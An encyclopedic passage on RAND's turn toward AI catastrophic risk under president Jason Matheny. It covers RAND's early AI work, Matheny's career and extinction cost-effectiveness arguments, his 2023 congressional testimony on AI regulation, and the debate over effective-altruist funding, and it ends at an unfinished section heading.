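# RAND under Jason Matheny and its turn toward AI risk

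## RAND and artificial intelligence before 2022, and Matheny's path to its presidency

RAND is a nonprofit research organization that studies public policy, mostly for the United States government. It is based in Santa Monica, California, and employs nearly 2,000 people. Its reputation rests largely on defense work, especially the theories of nuclear deterrence its analysts developed during the Cold War. Jason Matheny, an economist and former intelligence official, became its president in July 2022. Under him, RAND has made catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) one of its main subjects. RAND first worked on AI in the 1950s, and Matheny became interested in catastrophic risks in the early 2000s, but the two histories had little connection before his appointment.

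### What RAND does and who pays for it

RAND started after the Second World War as Project RAND, under a contract that the US Army Air Forces gave the Douglas Aircraft Company for research on future weapons. Douglas executives feared the arrangement would create conflicts of interest when the company competed for hardware contracts, and in 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation. Its researchers later also studied civilian subjects. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment of 1974 to 1982, for example, they tested how charging patients part of the cost of care affects spending and health.

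Much of RAND's defense work goes through federally funded research and development centers, which outside organisations run for government sponsors. RAND operates four: Project AIR FORCE for the Air Force, the Arroyo Center for the Army, the National Defense Research Institute for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and several other defense bodies, and the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center for the Department of Homeland Security. All four do only studies and analysis. The sponsors pay through master contracts, which RAND (2022) disclosed to Congress in January 2022.

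RAND took in $555.7 million in the year to September 2025, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Contracts and grants brought in $426.2 million of that, and federal agencies supplied 92% of the American part of this income. Contributions came to $96.7 million, up from $32.7 million the year before, and donors attached restrictions to about three quarters of the money. One donor accounted for roughly 68% of the gifts RAND had yet to receive at the end of the year. The contributions figure excludes research grants from private foundations, which RAND records under contracts and grants. Even so, the growth is large. In 2020, *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners* put philanthropic contributions at only $9.9 million, when RAND was hoping to raise $400 million in a new campaign. The 2020 and 2025 contribution figures may not count quite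 the same things.

A board of trustees appoints the president, who is also chief executive. The president has limited control over what RAND studies, because RAND says requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics. Gifts and a modest endowment pay for projects that RAND describes as "too new or too urgent" for its usual clients, and elsewhere as too big or too complex for them. The president probably has the most freedom over these projects, but can also shape the wider agenda by setting priorities, reorganising divisions and courting particular sponsors. Growth in contributions therefore matters more than their share of the budget implies, although donors who restrict their gifts also influence how the money is used.

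### The Logic Theorist

RAND was one of the places where AI began. Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of RAND worked with Herbert Simon, a social scientist at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems. Newell and Simon conceived it in December 1955. The memoir *Allen Newell* describes it as the program "usually thought of as the birth of artificial intelligence". The field adopted the name "artificial intelligence" only at the Dartmouth conference in the summer of 1956.

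The program worked in the propositional calculus, the branch of logic that deals with whole statements joined by words such as "not", "or" and "implies". Its theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Simon later recalled choosing the book largely because he happened to have a copy on his shelf, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. The three men wanted to show that a computer could solve a non-numerical problem by heuristic search, rather than to contribute to logic. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to reduce the number of possibilities to examine, but it sometimes misses the answer.

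An exhaustive program would generate every valid proof in turn until the wanted theorem appeared, and the number of proofs grows far too fast for that. The Logic Theorist worked backward from the theorem instead. It held a list of axioms and of theorems already proved, and applied a few methods to its target:

- Substitution: find an item on the list that becomes the target when other expressions replace its variables.
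- Detachment: if the target is B, find a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and make A the new target.
- Chaining: if the target is "A implies C", find a known theorem "A implies B" and make "B implies C" the new target.

The program added each new target to a list of subproblems and tried the same methods again on those. It succeeded when a subproblem matched something it already had.

An early theorem in the book, (p → ¬p) → ¬p, shows how substitution works. It means that if a statement implies its own negation, the statement is false. One of the axioms is (A ∨ A) → A, where ∨ means "or". Substituting ¬p for A gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines "p → q" as "¬p ∨ q", so ¬p ∨ ¬p is the same as p → ¬p, which completes the proof.

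Simon tested the program by hand before it ran on a machine. In January 1956 he gave family members and graduate students a card each, and each person acted as one component of the program. Shaw then got it running on RAND's computer, where it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the published one.

### Dreyfus's critique

Results like these encouraged large predictions. In 1957 Simon forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously. RAND also brought in one of the field's harshest early critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. According to Brey (2001), it recruited him as a consultant through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, and asked him to evaluate Newell and Simon's AI work.

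Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, described a pattern of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty. The chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for a proof that mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Pappus had published it around 300 AD. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a program that translated well. Dreyfus also pointed out that a program by Hao Wang had proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in under five minutes without heuristics, which weakened the case that human-like rules of thumb explained the success.

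Dreyfus needed a further argument to show that progress had to stop. He argued that people process information in ways that a digital computer cannot copy, because it needs discrete and unambiguous data. One of these ways is "fringe consciousness", an awareness of things at the edge of attention. Someone betting on a horse normally looks at its age, jockey and past results, but an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between jockey and owner might decide the race. A program could never finish checking every such fact, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss what a person would notice.

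Another human ability Dreyfus cited was telling the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. A computer would need a planning program to do this, and that program would need another to tell it which operations were essential, and so on without end unless the programmer stepped in. His remaining example was tolerance of ambiguity. A word's meaning depends on the other words around it. People leave meanings loose until they need them precise, but a computer has to settle every word before it can settle any one of them, which is circular.

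Dreyfus therefore concluded that digital computers could handle simple association, such as word-by-word translation from a mechanical dictionary, and simple formal systems such as checkers. He predicted that they would make only limited progress in complex formal systems such as chess, and none in informal activities such as understanding ordinary language. He recommended pairing computers with people and leaving true machine intelligence to some future device that was not digital. He compared researchers who kept pursuing it with digital computers to alchemists, whose early success in distilling quicksilver had persuaded them that they would eventually make gold.

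RAND printed the paper with a note that the views were the author's own. Newell and Simon attacked it. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. One chapter, headed "Liars?", addressed the charge that Simon had hidden his program's difficulties.

Dreyfus was right about the timetable, since no computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997. He was wrong about the limits of digital computers, which now outplay everyone at chess and go. They also translate and converse in ordinary language, which he had placed wholly beyond them. The language programs differ from those he criticised because they learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Dreyfus had himself quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon on the need for a computer whose single components "do not carry out simple,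 easily described functions", but he did not expect a digital machine to imitate one so well. He and his opponents argued about whether machines could become intelligent, not about the dangers if they did.

### AI research under Michael Rich

In the following decades, RAND's work on AI mostly served its usual clients. Digital Watch's *RAND Corporation*, for example, mentions a 1984 paper on using AI techniques in political and military war games. RAND's priorities before Matheny are clearest under Michael Rich, a lawyer who had spent his career there. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press, the trustees picked Rich in 2011 to succeed James Thomson as RAND's fifth president. He served from November 2011 until July 2022.

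Rich's signature theme was "Truth Decay", the diminishing role of facts and analysis in American public life. *Truth Decay*, his 2018 book with the political scientist Jennifer Kavanagh, identified four trends: growing disagreement about facts, a blurring of the line between fact and opinion, a rising volume of opinion relative to fact, and falling trust in sources that people used to respect. These trends threatened democracy and also RAND's own usefulness, because it sells analysis to governments.

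AI was a smaller subject, and RAND's researchers treated it mainly as a military technology. In a 2018 study, they asked experts on AI and on nuclear strategy to imagine the nuclear forces of 2040. Deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. The researchers' main worry was that AI could undermine this confidence, even without controlling a weapon, by combining data from many sensors to find mobile missile launchers and submarines. A country that merely believed its rival could do this might feel pressure to strike early. The researchers also thought better monitoring could reassure governments and reduce miscalculation.

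Congress ordered the next large study, a 2019 assessment of how ready the Defense Department was for AI. RAND found that the department's new AI center lacked the authority and budget to carry out its task, that useful data were hard to access, and that the department struggled to attract and keep skilled people. RAND also found that methods for testing and verifying AI systems were nowhere near good enough to guarantee safe performance in critical uses.

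A third study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), used a war game to explore crises in which both sides had autonomous systems. In the game, events moved at machine speed, which led to escalation the players had not intended. Machines were also poor at interpreting the signals people use to try to calm a crisis.

This work dealt with catastrophe in the form of nuclear war, and with safety in the sense of reliable equipment. The dangers it covered involved governments and their armed forces. None of the three studies focused mainly on an AI system escaping human control or a small group using one to cause mass death, the dangers that later became central to RAND's AI research.

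### Matheny's career before RAND

Matheny became interested in catastrophic risk through biology. He trained in public health and was working on an HIV prevention program in India when scientists announced that they had built the polio virus from scratch. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), Matheny concluded that someone might one day rebuild smallpox the same way. He wrote to Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment. Marshall's reply led to Matheny's first contacts in national security.

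He next worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that studied existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. His 2007 paper "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" dates from this period. His official 2023 biography for Congress, *Jason Matheny Biography*, lists this employer only as Oxford University.

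In 2009 Matheny joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He came to work on detecting biological weapons, but his best-known program there, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, was about forecasting. In 2011 the program began a contest between research teams. IARPA supplied questions with a clear answer and a deadline, such as whether a particular head of state would leave office by a given date. Each team recruited volunteers, combined their judgments and submitted a probability every day.

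IARPA scored the teams with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Over many questions, forecasters improve their average by being confident when they have good reason to be, but unjustified confidence worsens it sharply.

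The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, beat its rivals so decisively that IARPA dropped them after two years. The team found that a short course in probability improved forecasts and that people did better in groups that shared information. It also put its most accurate volunteers together in elite teams, where most of them stayed ahead of the other volunteers. When the team combined forecasts, it gave more weight to good forecasters. It then moved the combined forecast away from 50%, because people who each say 70% based on different evidence would usually be justified in saying more than 70% if they pooled that evidence.

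Tens of thousands of people took part in the program. In RAND's profile, Matheny drew the lesson that more diverse teams got better results. He had earlier stressed that people with the usual marks of expertise are typically not the best forecasters. Both lessons bear on how to run a think tank, but they help less with the subject that later occupied him. The contest used questions that resolved within months, and a forecaster can't build a similar track record on events that have never happened, such as human extinction.

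Matheny rose to become head of the agency, a post he held from 2015 to 2018. He required staff who proposed a new program to answer questions about its misuse. They had to say how long a rival state or terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, and whether the agency would regret developing it if someone leaked, stole or copied it. The questions did not forbid anything, but they made staff consider harm before the agency spent money. During the same years, Matheny co-chaired the interagency task force that wrote the federal government's plan for AI research, which the White House released in October 2016. One of the plan's seven strategies covered safety and security. It went beyond ordinary reliability and called for research on systems that might eventually rewrite their own software.

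After leaving IARPA, Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019. It started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a funder financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Matheny wanted the center to supply policy analysis that he thought Washington lacked. "Technologists don't always consider the details of policy," he said at the launch, and policymakers don't always consider the details of technology, according to a newspaper report that survives as Webiography's *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2024). He planned to begin with about 15 staff and grow to 35. The first topics he named were how far the American AI workforce depended on foreign citizens and how companies, universities and governments could protect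 information from theft. Existential risk was a priority for Open Philanthropy, but the center presented itself as a source of expertise on security.

In 2018, Congress appointed Matheny to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. When the commission asked for ideas in July 2019, RAND researchers sent proposals on subjects ranging from military deception to training robot soldiers. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. Their main concern was rivalry with China.

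That month Matheny moved to the White House, where Benjamin Buchanan, a colleague from CSET, also took a post. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Center for Arab American Philanthropy Names New Director; RAND Chooses Next CEO* lists three titles that Matheny held at once. He was a deputy assistant to President Biden for technology and national security, the coordinator for the same field at the National Security Council, and the deputy director for security matters at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He stayed until June 2022.

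On 7 June 2022 RAND (2022) announced that Matheny would become its sixth president on 5 July. The search committee had considered about 200 people. Michael Leiter, chair of the trustees, praised Matheny's vision and research experience and called him a "voracious consumer of RAND analysis" from his years in government. The announcement did not mention catastrophic risk, and it mentioned AI only in the name of the commission. By August, when RAND published its profile of him, Matheny's three priorities for the organisation were to make democracies more competitive, to counter the Truth Decay that Rich had written about, and to prevent technological disaster.

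## Matheny's case for working on AI risk, and the centers he built

Matheny published an argument for preventing technological disaster fifteen years before he made it a priority at RAND. The argument came from health economics and had little to do with AI.

### The arithmetic of extinction

Health economists compare treatments by their cost per year of life saved. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) applied the same method to preventing extinction. Analysts had mostly avoided the subject. Matheny suggested this might be because people think extinction is impossible, inevitable or beyond their control, consider it minor compared with other social problems, or find the philosophical difficulties too great.

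The argument uses expected value, which is the size of a gain multiplied by the probability of getting it. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from being born. Even a tiny reduction in its probability can therefore have a large expected value.

Matheny's example was a defense against asteroids. He supposed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did, with a steady population of 10 billion. That makes 1.6 × 10^16 future years of life. The record of past impacts suggests a chance of about one in a million per century that an asteroid big enough to cause extinction will strike. He then supposed that $20 billion would buy a system to find and deflect such asteroids, and that it would halve the risk for a century:

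0.5 × 10^−6 × 1.6 × 10^16 = 8 billion expected life-years

$20 billion ÷ 8 billion life-years = $2.50 per life-year

Even if humanity were sure to die out in 1,000 years, the asteroid system would cost only $4,000 per life-year, while American health programs commonly spend more than $100,000. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* later reused the figure of 1.6 × 10^16 life-years for work on pandemics, and Newberry extended the asteroid calculation in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*.

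The result depends on counting people who do not yet exist, and on giving a year of their lives the same weight as a year of life now. If only the 7 billion or so people then alive counted, with 40 years left each on average, the same system would no longer be so cost-effective, at roughly $140,000 per life-year. Some philosophers exclude or discount future generations. Matheny and his co-authors acknowledged the condition in a 2008 article that IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, republished, writing that reducing extinction risk should come first "if we value future human generations". They also distinguished sharply between a disaster that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody, because the species could probably recover from the first.

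AI took up very little of the 2007 paper. Matheny mentioned computers that repeatedly improve themselves as one of several theoretical technologies that might produce uniquely powerful weapons. The asteroid calculation is hard to repeat for AI. Geologists can count craters, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability, and no good way to measure how much a policy would lower it. Because the calculation counts so many future lives, a $20 billion program that cut the risk of extinction by one chance in a billion would still cost only $1,250 per life-year. Almost any program therefore looks worthwhile if someone is willing to guess that it helps a little, so the argument gives a reason to take AI risk seriously but little help in choosing what to do about it.

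### Effective altruism and government jobs

Matheny next asked where one person could do the most about such risks. He answered in a talk to followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good (Matheny, 2017). Part of the movement gives priority to existential risks. Matheny, who was then running IARPA, spoke as an effective altruist himself and said that government offered easy opportunities that "we should be picking as effective altruists".

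Matheny said he had joined the government because he did not think he was especially good at research on emerging risks and wanted to get money to people who were. He pointed out that even junior budget officials influence very large decisions, and that a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth a billion dollars in expectation. One IARPA biologist had more than $50 million to spend on ways to tell whether a DNA sequence sent to a synthesis machine is dangerous. Matheny also recommended think tanks, some of which had deeply influenced past administrations.

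The billion-dollar figure measures influence, not benefit. An official who moves $10 billion from one good program to a slightly better one adds much less than $10 billion of value, and one who moves it to a worse program does harm. Matheny partly allowed for this when he praised IARPA for spending a quarter of the DNA program's money on testing whether the work succeeded. He ended by inviting anyone interested in national security or global catastrophic risks to contact him, because he needed help.

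Matheny applied the same thinking in his first interview as RAND's president, telling RAND in 2022 that he hoped to be remembered for cutting the risk of human extinction by ".00000001 percent or greater". On the assumptions of the 2007 paper, even the smallest reduction in that range is worth 1.6 million years of life. He worried that attack had become much cheaper than defense. Making a virus from scratch cost about $100,000, he said, while developing a vaccine cost more than $1 billion, and nobody knew how to close the gap. He also called Truth Decay an existential risk, using the term more loosely than he had as a researcher.

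### What he asked Congress to do

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Congress soon wanted advice on AI. Matheny appeared before the House intelligence committee on 28 February 2023 and, according to RAND (2023), spoke about the threats from AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of new or altered organisms). Over the next four months he testified at three public hearings, and his proposals changed noticeably between them.

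On 8 March he warned the Senate's homeland security committee, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny 2023), about new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons. He thought the government was badly placed to deal with these dangers. Companies outside the national security system were building the technology faster than agencies could change their rules, and the people able to assess it worked mostly for those companies. AI also shows few of the outward signs that intelligence agencies usually use to tell a weapons program from a harmless one, or an accident from an attack.

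His requests that day were fairly cautious. He asked Congress to "consider" a regulatory framework after weighing the risks and benefits. He wanted the government to treat the powerful computers used for AI as critical infrastructure and perhaps to track where they went. He also proposed more spending on biological defense, as well as short-term government posts and security clearances for private-sector AI experts. In his spoken remarks, he added that those posts would need checks on conflicts of interest, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-25*.

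Six weeks later, on 19 April, he was more specific. Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out controls at several points in the making of a model for a Senate armed services subcommittee:

- Chips: strong export controls on the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, with licenses for harmless uses of chips that someone could slow down remotely.
- Reporting: a duty on companies, under the Defense Production Act, to tell the government about computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters.
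- Customers: a condition in Defense Department contracts that cloud companies check who their customers are before letting them train large models.
- Theft: strong cybersecurity requirements in the department's contracts with AI developers.

He also wanted research on controls inside the chips themselves that would stop anyone from training a large model without safeguards.

When answering questions at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny went beyond his written testimony and called for "a licensing regime". This would require companies to get the government's permission to build or release advanced AI, whereas a reporting rule would only require them to inform it. He said the government should be able to stop companies from freely sharing tools above a certain size and capability, and to demand guarantees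 of security before anyone deployed them.

Senator Mike Rounds asked Matheny about a recent open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Matheny thought a verifiable international pause would be close to impossible to arrange, and doubted that democracies would know how to use one. He wanted democracies to keep their lead. But he thought the best argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to improve their security. He considered the most likely scenario to be an attacker using a model that was stolen from the United States or built with American chips. Theft is a serious concern because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. On this view, a lead in AI is worth less if rivals can steal the results, so better security also helps the United States compete with China. The two goals conflict when safeguards slow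 American companies down and a rival does not adopt them.

Matheny took up that conflict on 22 June before the House science committee. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he argued that safety would help American companies sell AI. He said government standards and testing had made early aircraft, cars and medicines safer, which won customers' trust and, in time, world markets. He warned that a major AI accident could set back the American lead, as accidents had set back acceptance of nuclear power. He gave no figures for this history, which shows at most that regulation and market leadership can go together.

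This time his written proposals included reporting but not licensing. He asked for risk assessments before companies trained models, and for safety evaluations and red-team tests before they released them. In a red-team test, people try to make a system fail or do harm. He also proposed prize competitions for safety research, and work on how to design AI agents that keep to a set of values in every situation. The last proposal was the closest his written testimony came to addressing the danger of an AI system acting against its makers' wishes. The threshold for reporting a training run was now 10^26 operations, whereas April's was 10^27 bit operations. If a calculation with 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, the new threshold equals 1.6 × 10^27 bit operations, slightly above April's.

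Others in the room had doubts about strict regulation. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Congress often knew too little to design a licensing system and might make mistakes (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). She was more comfortable with registration, which would let outsiders audit models. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher, feared that heavy licensing would stop students from experimenting. Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts freely available models, compared AI to software in general and wanted rules for particular risky uses.

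Matheny's size thresholds largely address Chowdhury's concern, but not Delangue's. Another witness, the investor Shahin Farshchi, said the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train, so no student will cross the thresholds by accident. Regulating how models are used would let regulators wait until someone applies one to medicine or policing, but a person designing a pathogen at home will not ask a regulator first. To prevent that, regulators would have to restrict the model itself before its release, which would put some burden on the many people who would have used it harmlessly. Which approach is better depends on how much a freely available model helps an attacker, and Matheny had no measurements of that to give Congress in 2023.

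In September, RAND's Jeff Alstott gave testimony that explicitly built on Matheny's and took the proposals further. He called for oversight of AI hardware, training and release, and said this would not hold back American innovation.

### Choosing policies without a forecast

Matheny discussed how sure he was about AI risk more fully in a June 2023 conversation with Jordan Schneider than he could in congressional testimony. Schneider runs ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. In a part of the conversation published that December, *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), Matheny discussed a public statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that described AI as an extinction risk. He said that most leading researchers had agreed with the statement and that he had never seen them so united. They still disagreed about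 when the danger would arrive and what form it would take. It might come through cyber weapons, biological weapons, disinformation or misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

Schneider objected that Matheny, of all people, should not defer to experts, given what IARPA's forecasting tournament had found about them. Matheny replied that the tournament had cast doubt on the usual credentials but had not shown that expertise is worthless. His reply is fair, but it doesn't show that AI researchers are good at judging extinction risk.

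Matheny's better answer was that policymakers can act without a precise forecast. RAND has long worked on methods for "decision-making under deep uncertainty", in which analysts test policies against many possible futures and prefer one that does reasonably well in most of them to one that does best in the future they think most likely. For AI, Matheny suggested red-teaming, safety research, better security at laboratories and care over releasing models openly, which developers cannot undo if they later find a serious flaw.

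This approach suits AI better than the 2007 calculation because it does not require a probability. But it is mainly a way to choose among AI policies. A government dividing money between AI safety and malaria still has to judge how likely and how bad the AI disaster would be.

Biology remained the example Matheny knew best. The 1918 influenza killed between 50 and 100 million people in a year, and he doubted that the world could prevent such a pandemic today. He expected that engineers would be able to make viruses that spread before symptoms appear and kill far more of those infected. He did not think self-interest would reliably restrain governments. He believed Soviet laboratories had developed pathogens with no strategic purpose because ambitious projects brought their managers prestige and promotion. If given a year to run his own research team, he would have looked for guardrails on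 AI and synthetic biology comparable to those on nuclear technology.

He made the same connection in a Wired interview of 23 April 2024, warning that AI was making it easier to learn how to build biological weapons, according to the summary reposted in *RAND Corporation CEO On The Here-and-Now Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Extracts in beSpacific's *A National Security Insider Does the Math on the Dangers of AI* also describe him steering RAND toward work on threats to American democracy, on climate and energy, and on ways to compete with China without catastrophe.

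### Why a think tank

Matheny had founded CSET on the idea that if companies have the expertise and government has the authority, a research organization can carry knowledge from one to the other. RAND gave him far more people and a history with the subject. In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, he recalled that some early RAND employees turned down pensions because they expected to die in a nuclear war before retiring. He saw a similar urgency among the staff working on AI, biosecurity and Taiwan.

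He also valued some of the methods RAND developed in that period. Andrew Marshall had told him that war games were RAND's most important methodological contribution, ahead of game theory and deterrence theory, because they forced officials to notice their own unrealistic assumptions. War games are useful for studying a danger that has not yet occurred, although they can only test the possibilities their designers and players think of.

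Independence was another part of Matheny's case. He said that sponsors choose the question but do not control RAND's findings. He estimated that RAND's researchers persuade a sponsor to ask a better question perhaps a third of the time. Relying on commissions therefore limited what RAND could study, and he wanted more funding that was not tied to a sponsor's question. Foundations supplied much of it. He said RAND might now have more unrestricted funding than in its early years, though it was a smaller share of the total. Some of it paid for a new fellowship in technology and security policy, in which fellows chose how to spend about 80% of their time and spent the rest on analysis for policymakers.

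### The centers

RAND now houses most of its research on AI risk in a division called Global and Emerging Risks. Two of its centers dealt with the two threats Matheny had described to the House intelligence committee. Alstott led the Technology and Security Policy Center, which covered AI. The Meselson Center, which covered biological threats, is named after Matthew Meselson, a biologist who pressed the Nixon administration to support a ban on biological weapons.

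On 1 October 2025, RAND merged the two centers into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) and put Sella Nevo in charge. The merger fits Matheny's argument that much of the danger from AI comes from the help it could give someone making a pathogen, although the name no longer mentions biology.

Joel Predd leads the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which studies how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, could affect relations between states. Matheny's 2023 written testimony dealt mostly with people misusing or stealing models and with keeping the American lead, and it did not mention AGI. The center takes up the larger question of how governments might behave if they believed AGI was close and would give its owner a decisive advantage.

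The answer depends heavily on China, and Matheny thought RAND had too few China specialists. In 2023 he counted about 30, compared with slightly under 100 Soviet specialists at the height of the Cold War program. He wanted political scientists, linguists and sociologists to study how Xi Jinping gets information and makes decisions, but said that government sponsors were more willing to pay for military analysis. RAND has since set up a China Research Center under Jude Blanchette.

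In March 2026, RAND appointed Matan Chorev to lead Global and Emerging Risks.

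## The criticism over donors, the 2023 executive order and Anthropic, and RAND's replies

In October and December 2023, Politico reported on RAND's donors and on its part in Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Three groups of critics took up the subject for different reasons. AI researchers such as Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian argued that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. VentureBeat listed bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity as examples of what critics think gets neglected. Ethics watchdogs objected to wealthy donors with interests in AI paying for advice on how to regulate it. Republicans led by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas saw an attempt to protect large AI companies and control speech.

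The researchers generally want stricter rules on how companies and agencies use AI now, while Cruz wants fewer rules. But all of these critics could make their case from Matheny's public record. Before joining RAND, he had urged effective altruists to seek influence in government and think tanks. As its president, he asked Congress for a licensing regime and accepted millions of dollars from the movement's main funder.

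### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Open Philanthropy made at least eight gifts to RAND between April 2023 and September 2025, worth $56 million in total.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Who decides how RAND spends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund on emerging technology and security | Matheny |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same program and fund; RAND's graduate school; a China research center | Matheny |
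| By May 2024 | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Matheny |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program and research fund | Matheny |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Matheny |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Matheny |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training program, research fund, graduate school and China center | Matheny |
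| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities | Tied to the project |

The first gift came nine months after Matheny took office. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records that he chose how to spend it, and that his earlier work had impressed Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Some lists date a gift with nearly the same name only to 2024, but Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* dates it to April of that year. Matheny also had discretion over the larger gift in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, the August 2024 gift in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, and the May 2025 gift in Good Ventures' *RAND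 Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The exception is the Canary gift, which Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists as support for that project alone.

Matheny therefore controlled the use of $46 million of the $56 million. This weakens the charge that the funder dictated RAND's projects, but does not refute it. Open Philanthropy was funding a president whose priorities it already shared, and most of the gifts fell within its program on risks from advanced AI. It also gave repeatedly, so RAND had a reason to keep it satisfied even when a gift came with few conditions.

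Politico put the 2023 total at more than $15 million, a figure VentureBeat repeated, and Cruz put it at $16 million, the sum of the two AI gifts that year. Both figures leave out other grants. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* list four Good Ventures grants to RAND in 2023, of $10.5 million, $10 million, $5.5 million and about $0.7 million, a total of $26.7 million. The $10 million was probably an early payment of the biosecurity gift, which Open Philanthropy later listed at $14 million.

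Even the higher figure is only about 5% of RAND's revenue of $501.7 million in the year to September 2023. The gifts are much larger relative to contributions, the money over which RAND's leaders have most choice. Open Philanthropy gave $43.5 million from April 2023 to August 2024, and RAND received about $107 million in contributions over fiscal years 2023 and 2024. If RAND counted all the gifts as contributions in those years, Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the total. According to RAND, contributions rose from $14.8 million in fiscal 2022 to $74.6 million in fiscal 2023. Open Philanthropy's gifts account for less than half of that increase.

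The Global and Emerging Risks division's other listed donors include Longview, Founders Pledge and Effektiv Spenden, which all have links to effective altruism, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Tallinn gave $1 million to the Technology and Security Policy Center in 2025, plus $22,000 in matching funds, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. The Audacious Project, a funding collaborative, raised about $38 million for Canary, a project RAND shares with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million, which would leave roughly $21 million for RAND. The Pew Charitable Trusts, which have no particular tie to effective altruism, also support the division.

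RAND took money from donors with strong views before Matheny arrived. In 2020, under Michael Rich, it accepted a grant for work on American grand strategy from the Charles Koch Foundation, whose founder is known for backing libertarian causes. RAND's *How We're Funded* still lists that foundation and a related Koch group, Stand Together Trust, among more than 380 funders. This precedent makes it harder to argue that RAND changed its rules for effective altruists. The worry about scale remains, because a donor who supplies a large part of one division's budget can influence that division's agenda far more than one of several hundred funders can influence the whole organization.

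RAND says its research is "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever pays for it. It publishes its donors' names so outsiders can look for bias, though they can't tell from the names alone whether there is any. Sella Nevo, who then led the Meselson Center, told VentureBeat that effective altruists were until recently one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met them. That explains why RAND's experts have these connections, but it also means that an organization hiring from this field will tend to hire people who already think the danger is serious.

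### Who helped to write the executive order

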